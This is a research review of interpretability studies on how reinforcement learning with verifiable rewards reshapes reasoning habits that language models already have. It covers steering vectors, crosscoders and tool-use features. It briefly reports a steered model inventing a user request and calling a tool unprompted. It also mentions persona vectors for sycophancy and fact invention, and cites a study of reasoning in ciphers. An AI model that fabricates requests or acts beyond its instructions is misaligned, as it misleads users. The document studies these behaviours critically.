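After RLVR, a model often works through problems differently. It may abandon a failing approach and try another (backtracking), check intermediate results, break a problem into subgoals, or write that it is unsure. The base model may have learned these habits from human writing before any verifier rewarded them. Counting how often the base model shows a habit isn't enough to determine this, because a model can have most of what backtracking requires and still almost never start to backtrack.

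### Many "reasoning models" had no reinforcement learning

Much of the research on these habits examines DeepSeek-AI's R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models that learned the habits through supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers. Comparing one of them with its base therefore shows what imitating R1 changed. RLVR may change something else, because it can only reward what the model itself samples.

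The two kinds of training also lead to different behaviour. In one experiment, *BODHI* (2026) added an irrelevant step from another problem to a partial solution of a mathematics problem, then let the model continue. RL-trained models reached the right answer more often than their distilled counterparts, by about 4% to 7% for three models and 29% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Looking for the habit in the base model's text

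Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a small pretrained Qwen2.5 model reconsidered its own reasoning in 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model, did so in nearly all. They then had the pretrained model continue the distilled model's reasoning from the point where the distilled model had written "wait". The pretrained model's rate of reconsidering rose to 18.6%.

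So the pretrained model can produce the habit in a suitable context. But the borrowed text was in the distilled model's style, and a pretrained model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. Part of the increase may come from imitating hesitant writing, whether or not the model detected an error.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports a related test on models that were still in pretraining. The researchers gave a model reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait", and the model could go on to admit the mistake. This shows that pretraining teaches models to complete a correction. Because the researchers supplied the "Wait", the test doesn't show whether the models know when to begin one.

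### Computing a steering vector for a habit

To look for a habit inside a model, researchers compute a steering vector, the direction they will add to the activations. The usual method takes a difference of means:

v = mean activation where the habit occurs − mean activation where it doesn't

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token. At two places where the model backtracks, they are (2, 1) and (4, 1), with a mean of (3, 1). At two places where it doesn't, they are (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). The vector is the difference between these means, (2, −1). Adding it should make backtracking more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. Some researchers subtract the mean over all places instead. If the model backtracks at a fraction f of them, this multiplies the vector by 1 − f, so the direction stays the same.

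*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on 500 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the passages in which they backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each passage, the researchers averaged the activations over up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage, where the model's next step may be determined.

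The researchers had a candidate vector for every layer and chose among them by estimating how much adding each one would change the next-token probabilities. The estimated effect was largest in the middle layers. They ignored early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made each habit more frequent, and subtracting them made it less frequent.

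A single direction can therefore control a habit in these models. The experiment can't show where the direction came from, because all three models had already been through SFT on R1's answers.

### The cross-over test

An investigator can test whether a reasoning habit was already in the base model by computing one vector from the base model's activations and another from the trained model's, then adding each vector to both models. If the base model's vector produces the habit in both models, the base model already had a working mechanism for it. If that vector produces the habit only in the trained model, training has changed the effect of a direction that already existed in the base model.

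*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to backtracking. It compares Llama-3.1-8B, a purely pretrained base model, with the distilled model R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences, and both models then read those solutions.

| Vector computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
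|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The vectors worked best when the researchers took them from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The base model's vector worked about as well in the distilled model as the distilled model's own. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

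This is the clearest case so far of a repurposed representation, because the base model has the direction but only the trained model responds to it by backtracking. The researchers projected the direction onto the model's output vocabulary and found no significant push towards words like "wait", so it doesn't simply make those words more likely. They suspect it represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently.

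Researchers don't yet know what that is. When Ward and colleagues followed the direction through an ordinary solution, it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. They think it is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "wait"s, but far fewer than the vector did.

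Ward and colleagues' count of the words "wait" and "hmm" is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. They judged that about 83% of the sentences it picked out did backtrack. GPT-4o agreed for 63% of the sentences when there was no steering and only 48% at the strongest setting they checked, so some of the measured increase may be extra words rather than extra backtracking. The count would also miss a base model that backtracked in other words, as in Zhu, Jiang and colleagues' example of a pretrained model reflecting, where one step begins with "Reconsider".

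Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also computed a reflection vector that could raise or lower reflection in both the pretrained model and the distilled one, which seems to contradict the empty left-hand column of the table. One possible reason is that they took the vector from the token immediately before "wait", where activations already contain the prediction of that word, so adding the vector may produce the word directly. Another is that they used Qwen, whose small models backtrack more on their own, while Ward and colleagues used Llama. Running both methods on both model families would separate these explanations.

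Running the cross-over test on an RLVR-trained model and its own base would be even more useful, because Ward's result comes from one distilled model. That result shows that fine-tuning can repurpose a representation, but not how often RLVR does so.

### Low confidence as a trigger for backtracking

The abstract signal behind backtracking may be related to doubt. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies the moments when a model has just proposed an answer and can either stop or reconsider. It examines R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was distilled, and Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3 32B, which were trained with both SFT and RL.

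At each proposed answer, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence vector by subtracting the mean activation for low-confidence answers from the mean for high-confidence ones. Subtracting this vector at a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. They used no examples of backtracking to compute the vector, so it probably captures something that influences the decision to backtrack. A vector computed from the decision itself barely changed the confidence the models stated.

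Backtracking often leaves the answer unchanged. In 84–89% of rollouts the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. More backtracking after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model corrects more mistakes. Cheng and colleagues didn't test base models. Computing the confidence vector in a base model and comparing it with Ward's would show whether RLVR connected an existing representation of uncertainty to backtracking.

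### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Steering one habit at a time can't show how much of a model's improvement depends on such habits. Some of the same researchers built a hybrid model to try to find out. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) propose that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already carry out.

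They began by sorting the trained model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, on the averages. Each feature served as a category, and a language model named the categories from examples, using names such as "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition".

To get a vector for each category, the researchers ran the base model on the trained model's solutions to nearly 9,800 problems and marked every place where the base model's most probable next token differed from what the trained model had written. The SAE assigned each place to a category. The researchers then optimised each category's vector so that adding it to the base model made the trained model's token more probable. They also trained a small network to set the strength each time a vector was added.

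For each new problem, both models process the text so far and predict the next token. If their predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the SAE uses the trained model's activations to pick a category, the software adds that category's vector to the base model, and the base model generates the token. Unlike the token-replacement hybrid described earlier, this one never copies a token from the trained model.

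In one example, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, then wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17. The base model on its own got it wrong.

The researchers measured what share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models the hybrid closed. The RL models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied RL directly to pretrained Qwen models.

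| Base model | Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT | −3% | 1% | −6% |
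| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

On average, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL models, but for the two larger ones it closed only about half of the gap on the harder MATH problems. For the four distilled models, the average was about 8.5%. (The abstract gives 11%, which matches the table only if QwQ-32B is counted as a distilled model.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

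### What a 76% recovery proves

The hybrid shows that a base model can write much better solutions than it normally does when steered in the right direction at the right moments. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Recovery fell to 20–28% with randomly chosen categories, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the learned vectors. Steering at random moments recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

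It is less certain that the vectors represent mechanisms the base model already had. Ward's vector was an average of the base model's own activations, but Venhoff's 2026 vectors were optimised to make the base model predict the trained model's tokens, so they could contain some of what RL taught. A vector labelled "Performing Calculations" may also do more than start a calculation.

A high recovery also doesn't establish that RL teaches only "when", since RL could have built new mechanisms that decide when to check or start again. The trained model's entire network runs at every token to decide whether to steer and which category to use. If RL had built a new circuit for noticing mistakes, the hybrid would benefit from it, and the method would count that benefit as part of the timing.

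Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too rare to determine the answers, since it was applied to only about 5–12% of tokens in the hybrids for the RL models. That is weak evidence, because replacing about 4% of tokens recovered most of the gain from RLVR in the earlier token-replacement experiment.

Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. The base model and the hybrid received only the question and a short instruction to answer it, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step. The researchers deliberately kept the base prompt bare so that any reasoning would come from the steering. But Du and colleagues found that a few worked examples in the prompt could nearly close the gap on GSM8K for another pair of models, and steering may partly have the same effect as those examples. The categories steered most often in the RL pairs also suggest this, since they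 are mostly ordinary steps such as calculating, listing the given data and stating the answer, and don't include backtracking or doubt. Testing the base model with a better prompt would show how much of the 76% is due to the vectors.

The contrast with distilled models also has a rival explanation. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze a model and trained one fixed vector per layer to make it imitate a teacher. When the teacher was an RL-trained version of the same model, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. They worked much worse with teachers that hadn't been through RL, which Cai and colleagues attribute to how far the teacher's output probabilities were from the student's. A fixed vector is enough when the two are close, but when they are far apart, the right correction varies more from one token to the next, and a fixed vector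 can't supply it.

By this account, the low recovery for distilled models could mean that a handful of vectors is too crude to reproduce a large change, even if the base model already had every mechanism. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may be at fault. Their hybrids for distilled models also had to steer 12–24% of tokens, which is consistent with a wider gap. Cai and colleagues froze R1-Distill and Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason at length, so their result is only weak evidence of how RL changes a purely pretrained model.

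Training the vectors directly on the reward avoids learning from a reasoning model's text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) did this with RLVR on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, freezing all the weights and training only vectors added at every token. In most layers, a single vector improved accuracy, and many recovered a substantial part of the gain from full training. Each vector was the same at every token, and no RL model chose when to apply it, so the frozen network must have made its effect on behaviour differ from point to point.

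A steering vector can succeed for a trivial reason. In the Qwen model, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making the answer begin with "To". Simply putting "To" at the start of the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Researchers should therefore check which words a steering vector promotes, and whether supplying those words has the same effect, before calling it a reasoning mechanism.

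### Why some base models gain more from the same training

If RLVR mostly strengthens habits the base model already has, a model that starts with more of them should improve more. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running RL on two pretrained models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

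Qwen and Llama both started with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already backtracked, checked its work, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy rose.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly. They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen habits, and then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, so the benefit didn't come from seeing correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30–35%, so the length of the examples alone doesn't explain the improvement.

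Fine-tuning on Countdown might have taught Llama tricks specific to the game, so the researchers also continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that showed the habits. They trained a control version on pages that mostly lacked the habits. One language model had rewritten both sets of pages in the same format. After RL, the version trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little.

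These are the best experiments on whether existing habits affect what RLVR achieves, because the researchers changed the habits and kept the RL the same. They cover only small models and one game, so other tasks may depend on other habits. They also show why an investigator has to know a model's full training history, since the Llama that learned from Claude's solutions got its habits from SFT, and RL then selected among them.

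When Llama started with all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking but suppressed subgoal setting and working backwards. Yet each suppressed habit survived when Llama had learned only that habit and backtracking. Whether a habit survives seems to depend on which others the model can use instead, as the push formula would suggest.

Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to count the habits in the written text, so a change in wording can look like a change in method. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as noting that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. Someone counting written checks could wrongly conclude that training had suppressed checking, because the model still rejected wrong combinations and stopped at the right one.

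## Looking for mechanisms that training built

The steering experiments show that a pretrained model already has much of what it uses after RLVR, but they can't show that it has all of it. Some of the improvement might come from components that do something no part of the base model did. Several research groups report attention heads or features that they think are new in this way.

A component of the RL model counts as new only if it affects what the model does and has no working counterpart in the base model. Establishing the second condition requires a search method that rarely misses counterparts that exist. For example, if a method finds 95% of existing counterparts and the RL model has 2,000 features, it will report about 100 of them as new even if RLVR built none.

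An investigator can measure this error rate before trusting the count. They can take features that both models are known to have and check how often the search misses them. They can also run the whole comparison on two models that can't differ by a new mechanism, such as the base model and a copy trained for only a few steps. The rate at which the method reports new mechanisms in that pair is its false alarm rate.

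### Attention heads that appear during training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) claim that training for reasoning produces new, specialised attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, once with GRPO and once with SFT on the same mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they saved the model and traced a circuit in it.

The tracing method scores edges, the connections between components, much as Zhang, Hao and colleagues did, but it compares two versions of the input, called clean and corrupted:

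score = (sender's output on the clean input − its output on the corrupted input) · (average gradient at the receiver)

The method averages the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities over several inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. For example, a component's output might equal its input up to 1 and stay at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input seems not to matter, but lowering it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The gradient averages 0.5 between 0 and 2, and multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the true effect, 1.

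Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then dropped the weaker ones. They called a head "emergent" if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the starting model's.

SFT added many heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, heads joined and left throughout the run, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Few remained at the end, and they overlapped little with the SFT heads. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO activates different heads and drops those that don't lead to rewards. The pattern was similar at first in a small Llama model, but after step 500 GRPO activated many more heads, spread over the early and middle layers.

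Part of the contrast could come from the size of the updates, since the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that of the main GRPO run. The larger problem is that the method counts a head as emergent when its score passes a cut-off, so a small change in score can make a head appear or disappear. Heads with scores near the cut-off would produce the same pattern without any search.

The researchers also used different text to find each circuit. For the starting model, the clean input contained one of its own typical openings, such as "We'll use Python to help us", and the corrupted input contained an opening from a reasoning model. For the trained model, they swapped the two. A head can therefore appear in the trained model's circuit because it responds to the reasoning model's opening, even if training never changed the head.

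Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written thinking, depending on a marker in the prompt. In another experiment in the same paper, Park and colleagues turned the thinking off and found many more heads in the circuit. The weights were the same in both cases, so a head can "emerge" because the text changed, without any training.

The interventions are more informative, and they count against the idea that GRPO built new mechanisms. The researchers took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school problems and halved their strength in the starting model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, the equivalent of going from four solved problems to one. Its scores rose on two easier sets, from 56% to 63% on MATH and from 38.5% to 42.1% on AMC, another school competition. Halving idle heads would have changed nothing, so at least some of these heads already affected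 the model's answers before training, although Park and colleagues describe such heads as negligible at that stage.

It's hard to tell what these heads did. Making them 1.3 times as strong also improved the MATH score, from 56% to 60%. Since strengthening and weakening them both helped, the gain probably comes from disturbing the model in some general way, or from chance.

The ablations have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues set 5 to 10 heads at a time to zero in two R1-Distill models, which learned by imitation and not by RLVR:

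| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads found only in the starting model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

Removing the emergent heads from the smaller model lowered its AIME score by one problem and hurt its AMC score less than removing old heads did. In the larger model, AIME scores went up whichever heads the researchers removed. Removing the trivia heads brought the smaller model to zero on mathematics, which suggests that zeroing a few heads can break a small model whether or not those heads are involved in reasoning. Park and colleagues report that zeroing about ten of the heads that emerged in their own SFT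 run often brought scores close to zero. That result therefore needs a control that removes the same number of random heads from the same layers, preferably by setting them to their average output so that later layers don't receive inputs unlike those in training.

Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly tunes existing pathways and doesn't build new ones from scratch, which is close to the sceptical view. The SFT heads may still be new mechanisms, but nobody has yet searched the starting model for other heads that perform the same function.

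### Thirteen features that start near zero

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the clearest claim that training built new features. The paper tracks features through 29 checkpoints of a GRPO run, from step 2 to step 58, using ReasonScore, which measures how closely a feature is tied to a list of reasoning words. The scores of 13 features began close to zero and rose steadily until they were clearly positive. Because these features seemed inactive at the start, the paper concludes that RLVR built them rather than only giving more weight to existing circuits.

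They describe four of the 13 in detail. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is" before a boxed result, and another to the beginning of a planned step, such as "Identify the condition" or "Determine the angles". A third responds to "we can write", which introduces an equation, and the fourth to words used to start a solution, such as "test", "using" and "start".

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could surely already produce the behaviours these features are named after. It scored about 64% on MATH-500 before this training, and its answers averaged around 510 tokens at the first step of another run in the same study. A model that solves most of these problems in several hundred tokens must already introduce equations and announce results, so only the internal features could be new.

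A score near zero is weak evidence even for that, because ReasonScore is a difference between two quantities. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2% of all activation on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words, and its evenness factor is 0.5. Its score is 0.2% × 0.5 − 0.1% = 0, even though the feature is active. If its activity then spreads evenly over the reasoning words, the factor rises to 1 and the score to 0.001, so the feature seems to emerge although its share of activation hasn't changed.

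Training the sparse autoencoder only on the final checkpoint also biases the result the same way. If training slightly rotated an existing representation, the autoencoder would detect it only weakly at the start of training. In the work on backtracking, for instance, the base and distilled models' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so an autoencoder aligned with the distilled model's direction would pick up the base model's at about three quarters of its strength. That reduction can easily drop a feature out of the strongest few that the autoencoder keeps.

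Some of the 24,576 features will also climb steadily by chance. A test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would still let through about 25 features. Tracking the same dictionary over a run with random rewards would show how many features climb steadily when the rewards carry no information about correctness.

Another list in the study makes it look even less likely that training built new mechanisms. Using a different selection method, the researchers name 26 features that grew during training on the full set of problems, including ones that promote "odd", "rotation" and "multiplication". The model was pretrained for mathematics, so it already had the concept of an odd number before the 58 steps of reinforcement learning.

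Steering the base model along each of the 13 directions would show whether its later layers already respond to them. If steering along the "Identify the condition" direction made the base model plan its steps, the mechanism that uses the feature would predate the training. Ablating the 13 features in the RL model would show whether they affect its output. The study reports neither test, so it doesn't show that these features meet either half of the standard.

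### Features that only one model has

An autoencoder trained on one model describes that model best, which is a poor starting point for a claim about two. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models' activations on the same text. Each feature has two directions, one for each model, and their lengths show which model uses it:

relative norm for model A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

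A feature that both models use equally has a relative norm of 0.5, and one that exists only in model A has a relative norm of 1.

In practice, crosscoder features rarely reach 1, because training rewards each feature for helping to reconstruct both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model this way. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama averaged only 0.89, so the typical direction was still about an eighth as long in Qwen as in Llama. A crosscoder of this kind is likely to miss new mechanisms or blend them with old ones.

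An alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of its dictionary for each model. A feature in model A's section can't be used to reconstruct model B's activations. This makes model-specific features easier to find, but the design also guarantees that some will appear, even if the two models are identical.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both kinds of error with artificial data. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions, gave each of two imaginary models about 51 that the other lacked, and generated 800 million pairs of activations. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably true for real language models. It usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no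 concept. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so stopping a crosscoder's training too early will leave some exclusive concepts undetected.

In real models, nobody knows which features are truly exclusive to one model, so they propose a check that doesn't use the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a supposedly exclusive direction. They then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and a language model rates how similar the effects are. If the translated direction has the same effect in the second model, the feature wasn't exclusive. For a base model and its RL version, this check would be close to the cross-over test used for backtracking, and just as useful.

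### One feature for calling tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied the dedicated design to reinforcement learning. They compared the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to write fixed-format requests to tools, such as a function that splits a list. To make sure their findings didn't depend on one choice of settings, they trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved sections.

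Their main result is that a single feature from the RL model's section can control the behaviour. Strengthening it at a middle layer of the RL model raised the share of answers that called a listed tool by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features for a similar gain of 70 points. A single feature had a large effect in seven of the nine layers they tried.

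The feature is active on the markers that open a tool call and on similar fixed text, so it seems to represent the format more than any understanding of tools. In one example, the prompt listed seven tools but contained no clear request, and the RL model sensibly asked what the user wanted. With the feature strengthened, the model made up a user request to split the numbers 1 to 5 into pairs, then called the right tool to do it. The scoring rule counted this as a success because it checks only whether the answer names a listed tool, not whether the user needed one.

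The 65 points are also an optimistic estimate. Shportko and colleagues tried many combinations of strength and number of features on 40 prompts, and the figure comes from the best one, which they didn't retest on new prompts.

Passing the RL model's activations through a crosscoder and back raised its score on 100 prompts from 19% to an average of 50%, although this should have left the model roughly unchanged. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder filters out noise. The limit of 200 tokens per answer may also explain the gain. The RL model writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool, so anything that made it call the tool sooner would raise the score without improving its tool use. Counting how many answers hit the limit would test this.

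The features exclusive to the RL model don't contain the whole ability. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, its score rose from 0% to 6.8% on average, even though those features can't contribute to the base model's reconstruction. The base model sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose, but it didn't produce the required format in any of the 48 tests. Strengthening 38 shared features in the RL model gave a gain of 62.5 points, almost as large as the gain from the one exclusive feature. Choosing a tool seems to depend partly on representations that both models have, while producing the exact format seems to depend more on the RL model's own features.

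Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved section is a "filter" that concentrates what is specific to the RL model, rather than a "sink" that collects all of it. As further evidence, they discouraged the crosscoders from using the reserved section. The RL model's average gain from reconstruction then fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points when each model had 5% of the dictionary reserved for it, and from 35.2 to 32.0 when it had 10%. This evidence is weak because each average covers only six crosscoders, and the six gains that averaged 35.2 ranged from 14 to 64 points. The shared features and the change in the base model support the conclusion better.

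Whether reinforcement learning built the tool feature is still unknown, and the researchers don't claim that the base model lacked the ability. They steered only the RL model, and they didn't try a better prompt to get tool calls from the base model. A pretrained model that has never seen this format will score 0% even if it could follow the format after two examples. Adding those examples to the base model's prompt would be the easiest next experiment.

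### Planting a feature to test the search

All of these searches would be easier to judge if researchers knew how often they succeed on a real training run. Du and colleagues, who track features with one shared dictionary for all checkpoints, say they designed a synthetic benchmark to measure this, with target features known by construction, but their paper reports no results from it. Their main finding is that RLVR mostly changes existing formatting features, but without those results, readers can't tell how likely the method was to detect a new one.

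A dictionary trained on pooled data from all 13 checkpoints may be unlikely to capture a feature that emerged late in training. A feature that existed only in the last two checkpoints would appear in at most two thirteenths of the data, and only on problems where the model uses it. Common features that occur throughout the data could take its place in the dictionary. Pooling is still fairer than training the dictionary on the final checkpoint alone, but it makes missing a new feature more likely.

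Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial data to measure how well a crosscoder separates known directions, but no model learned those directions through rewards. A fuller test would use RLVR to train a model on a newly invented rule and, in a second run, on a rule the model already knew. A good method should find something new only in the first run.

### Tasks that the base model can't have practised

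Invented tasks also help with searching the base model, because their designer can make sure that no pretraining text contains the answer. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues made up functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model the individual functions through supervised training. Then they used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers, on problems that apply one function to the result of another.

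The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in training. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Supervised training on the same kind of problems produced neither effect. This is good evidence that RLVR can produce an ability the model didn't show before, and that the ability is more general than memorised answers.

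The ability to compose two functions isn't yet evidence of a new circuit. A model that reasons in writing can work out the inner function, write down the result, and then apply the outer function to that result. Each step uses something the model learned earlier, and the only new part may be the habit of doing one after the other. To find out whether training built anything more, a researcher would have to look at how the model carries the intermediate result from one step to the next.

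Sun, Cao and colleagues went further in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) by choosing families of programming problems on which the starting model failed in every one of many attempts. During RLVR, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. "Grokking" is the usual name for this kind of sudden success after long apparent failure. The model needed help to get there, such as a first phase of training that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The trained models did well on new problems from the same families and on recombinations of what they had learned, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

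Neither experiment shows that every pair of skills will combine. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger tested whether language models can reason in 28 ciphers, using prompts and supervised fine-tuning instead of RLVR. Many models could translate a cipher into English accurately and solve the mathematics problems in English, but did much worse on the problems when they had to reason in the cipher. They did better with ciphers that are common in pretraining text, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data. Having both skills is evidently not enough to combine them, though reinforcement learning might still succeed where these methods did not.

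### How a working combination could form

These results suggest how RLVR could build a circuit for one kind of task from mechanisms the model already has. The model occasionally uses two of them in an order that produces a correct answer, the verifier rewards that answer, and training makes the order more likely until the model uses it every time.

The first step is more likely than a test of the base model suggests, because training draws far more samples than any test. Suppose a combination works once in 20,000 rollouts. Sampling the base model 1,000 times gives about a 5% chance of seeing it. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, in which the same combination would have appeared about 265 times even if training never made it more common. GRPO also gives such a rare success a much larger advantage than a common one. So a base model that fails hundreds of times may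 still contain everything that training later reinforces.

With partial credit, a program that passes two of ten tests gets some reward, so training can strengthen one part of the solution before the model has ever produced the whole. This may be why partial credit helped on problems that the model never fully solved at first.

The sudden rise in reward doesn't require a sudden change inside the model either. In the simplest case, the model chooses between one strategy that always works and one that never does. By the push formula, the working strategy gains in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so its growth accelerates at first. Going from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 74 times as long as going from 0.1 to 0.2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this to about 8 times, but in a real run many groups contain no success when the probability is low.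 On a graph of the reward, this steady learning looks like a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

To find out whether RLVR connected two mechanisms, an investigator should test the connection directly rather than infer it from the reward curve. The investigator gives the base model and the RL model the same correct solution, up to the point where the second mechanism has to use the first one's result, and then replaces that result inside each model with one from a different problem. If only the RL model's next step changes to fit the replacement, RLVR has created a new connection. If the base model's next step changes to fit it too, the connection already existed, and training taught the model to reach the point where it could use it.

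## Measuring changes in human-like traits

RLVR may make a model sound more confident, admit ignorance less often, or play a character less convincingly, even though the verifier checks none of these things. The model probably learned such traits from the people in its pretraining text, so we can ask the same questions about them as about checking and backtracking: which traits training strengthened, which it suppressed, and whether the change appears inside the model as well as in its answers.

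### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes an explanation of where these traits come from. On this account, a pretrained model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some representation of the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, by strengthening some traits and weakening others. Training on a response should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, even in unrelated situations.

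Some of the evidence comes from inside models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work well on its post-trained version, so many features seem to keep their meaning. Features that are active on human examples of sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm in ordinary text also produce those behaviours in the Assistant when researchers steer with them. Marks and colleagues also cite Runjin Chen and colleagues, who found "persona vectors", directions that control traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Both prompts and fine-tuning can move a model along these directions. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. The same axis exists in the pretrained models, so post-training didn't create it.

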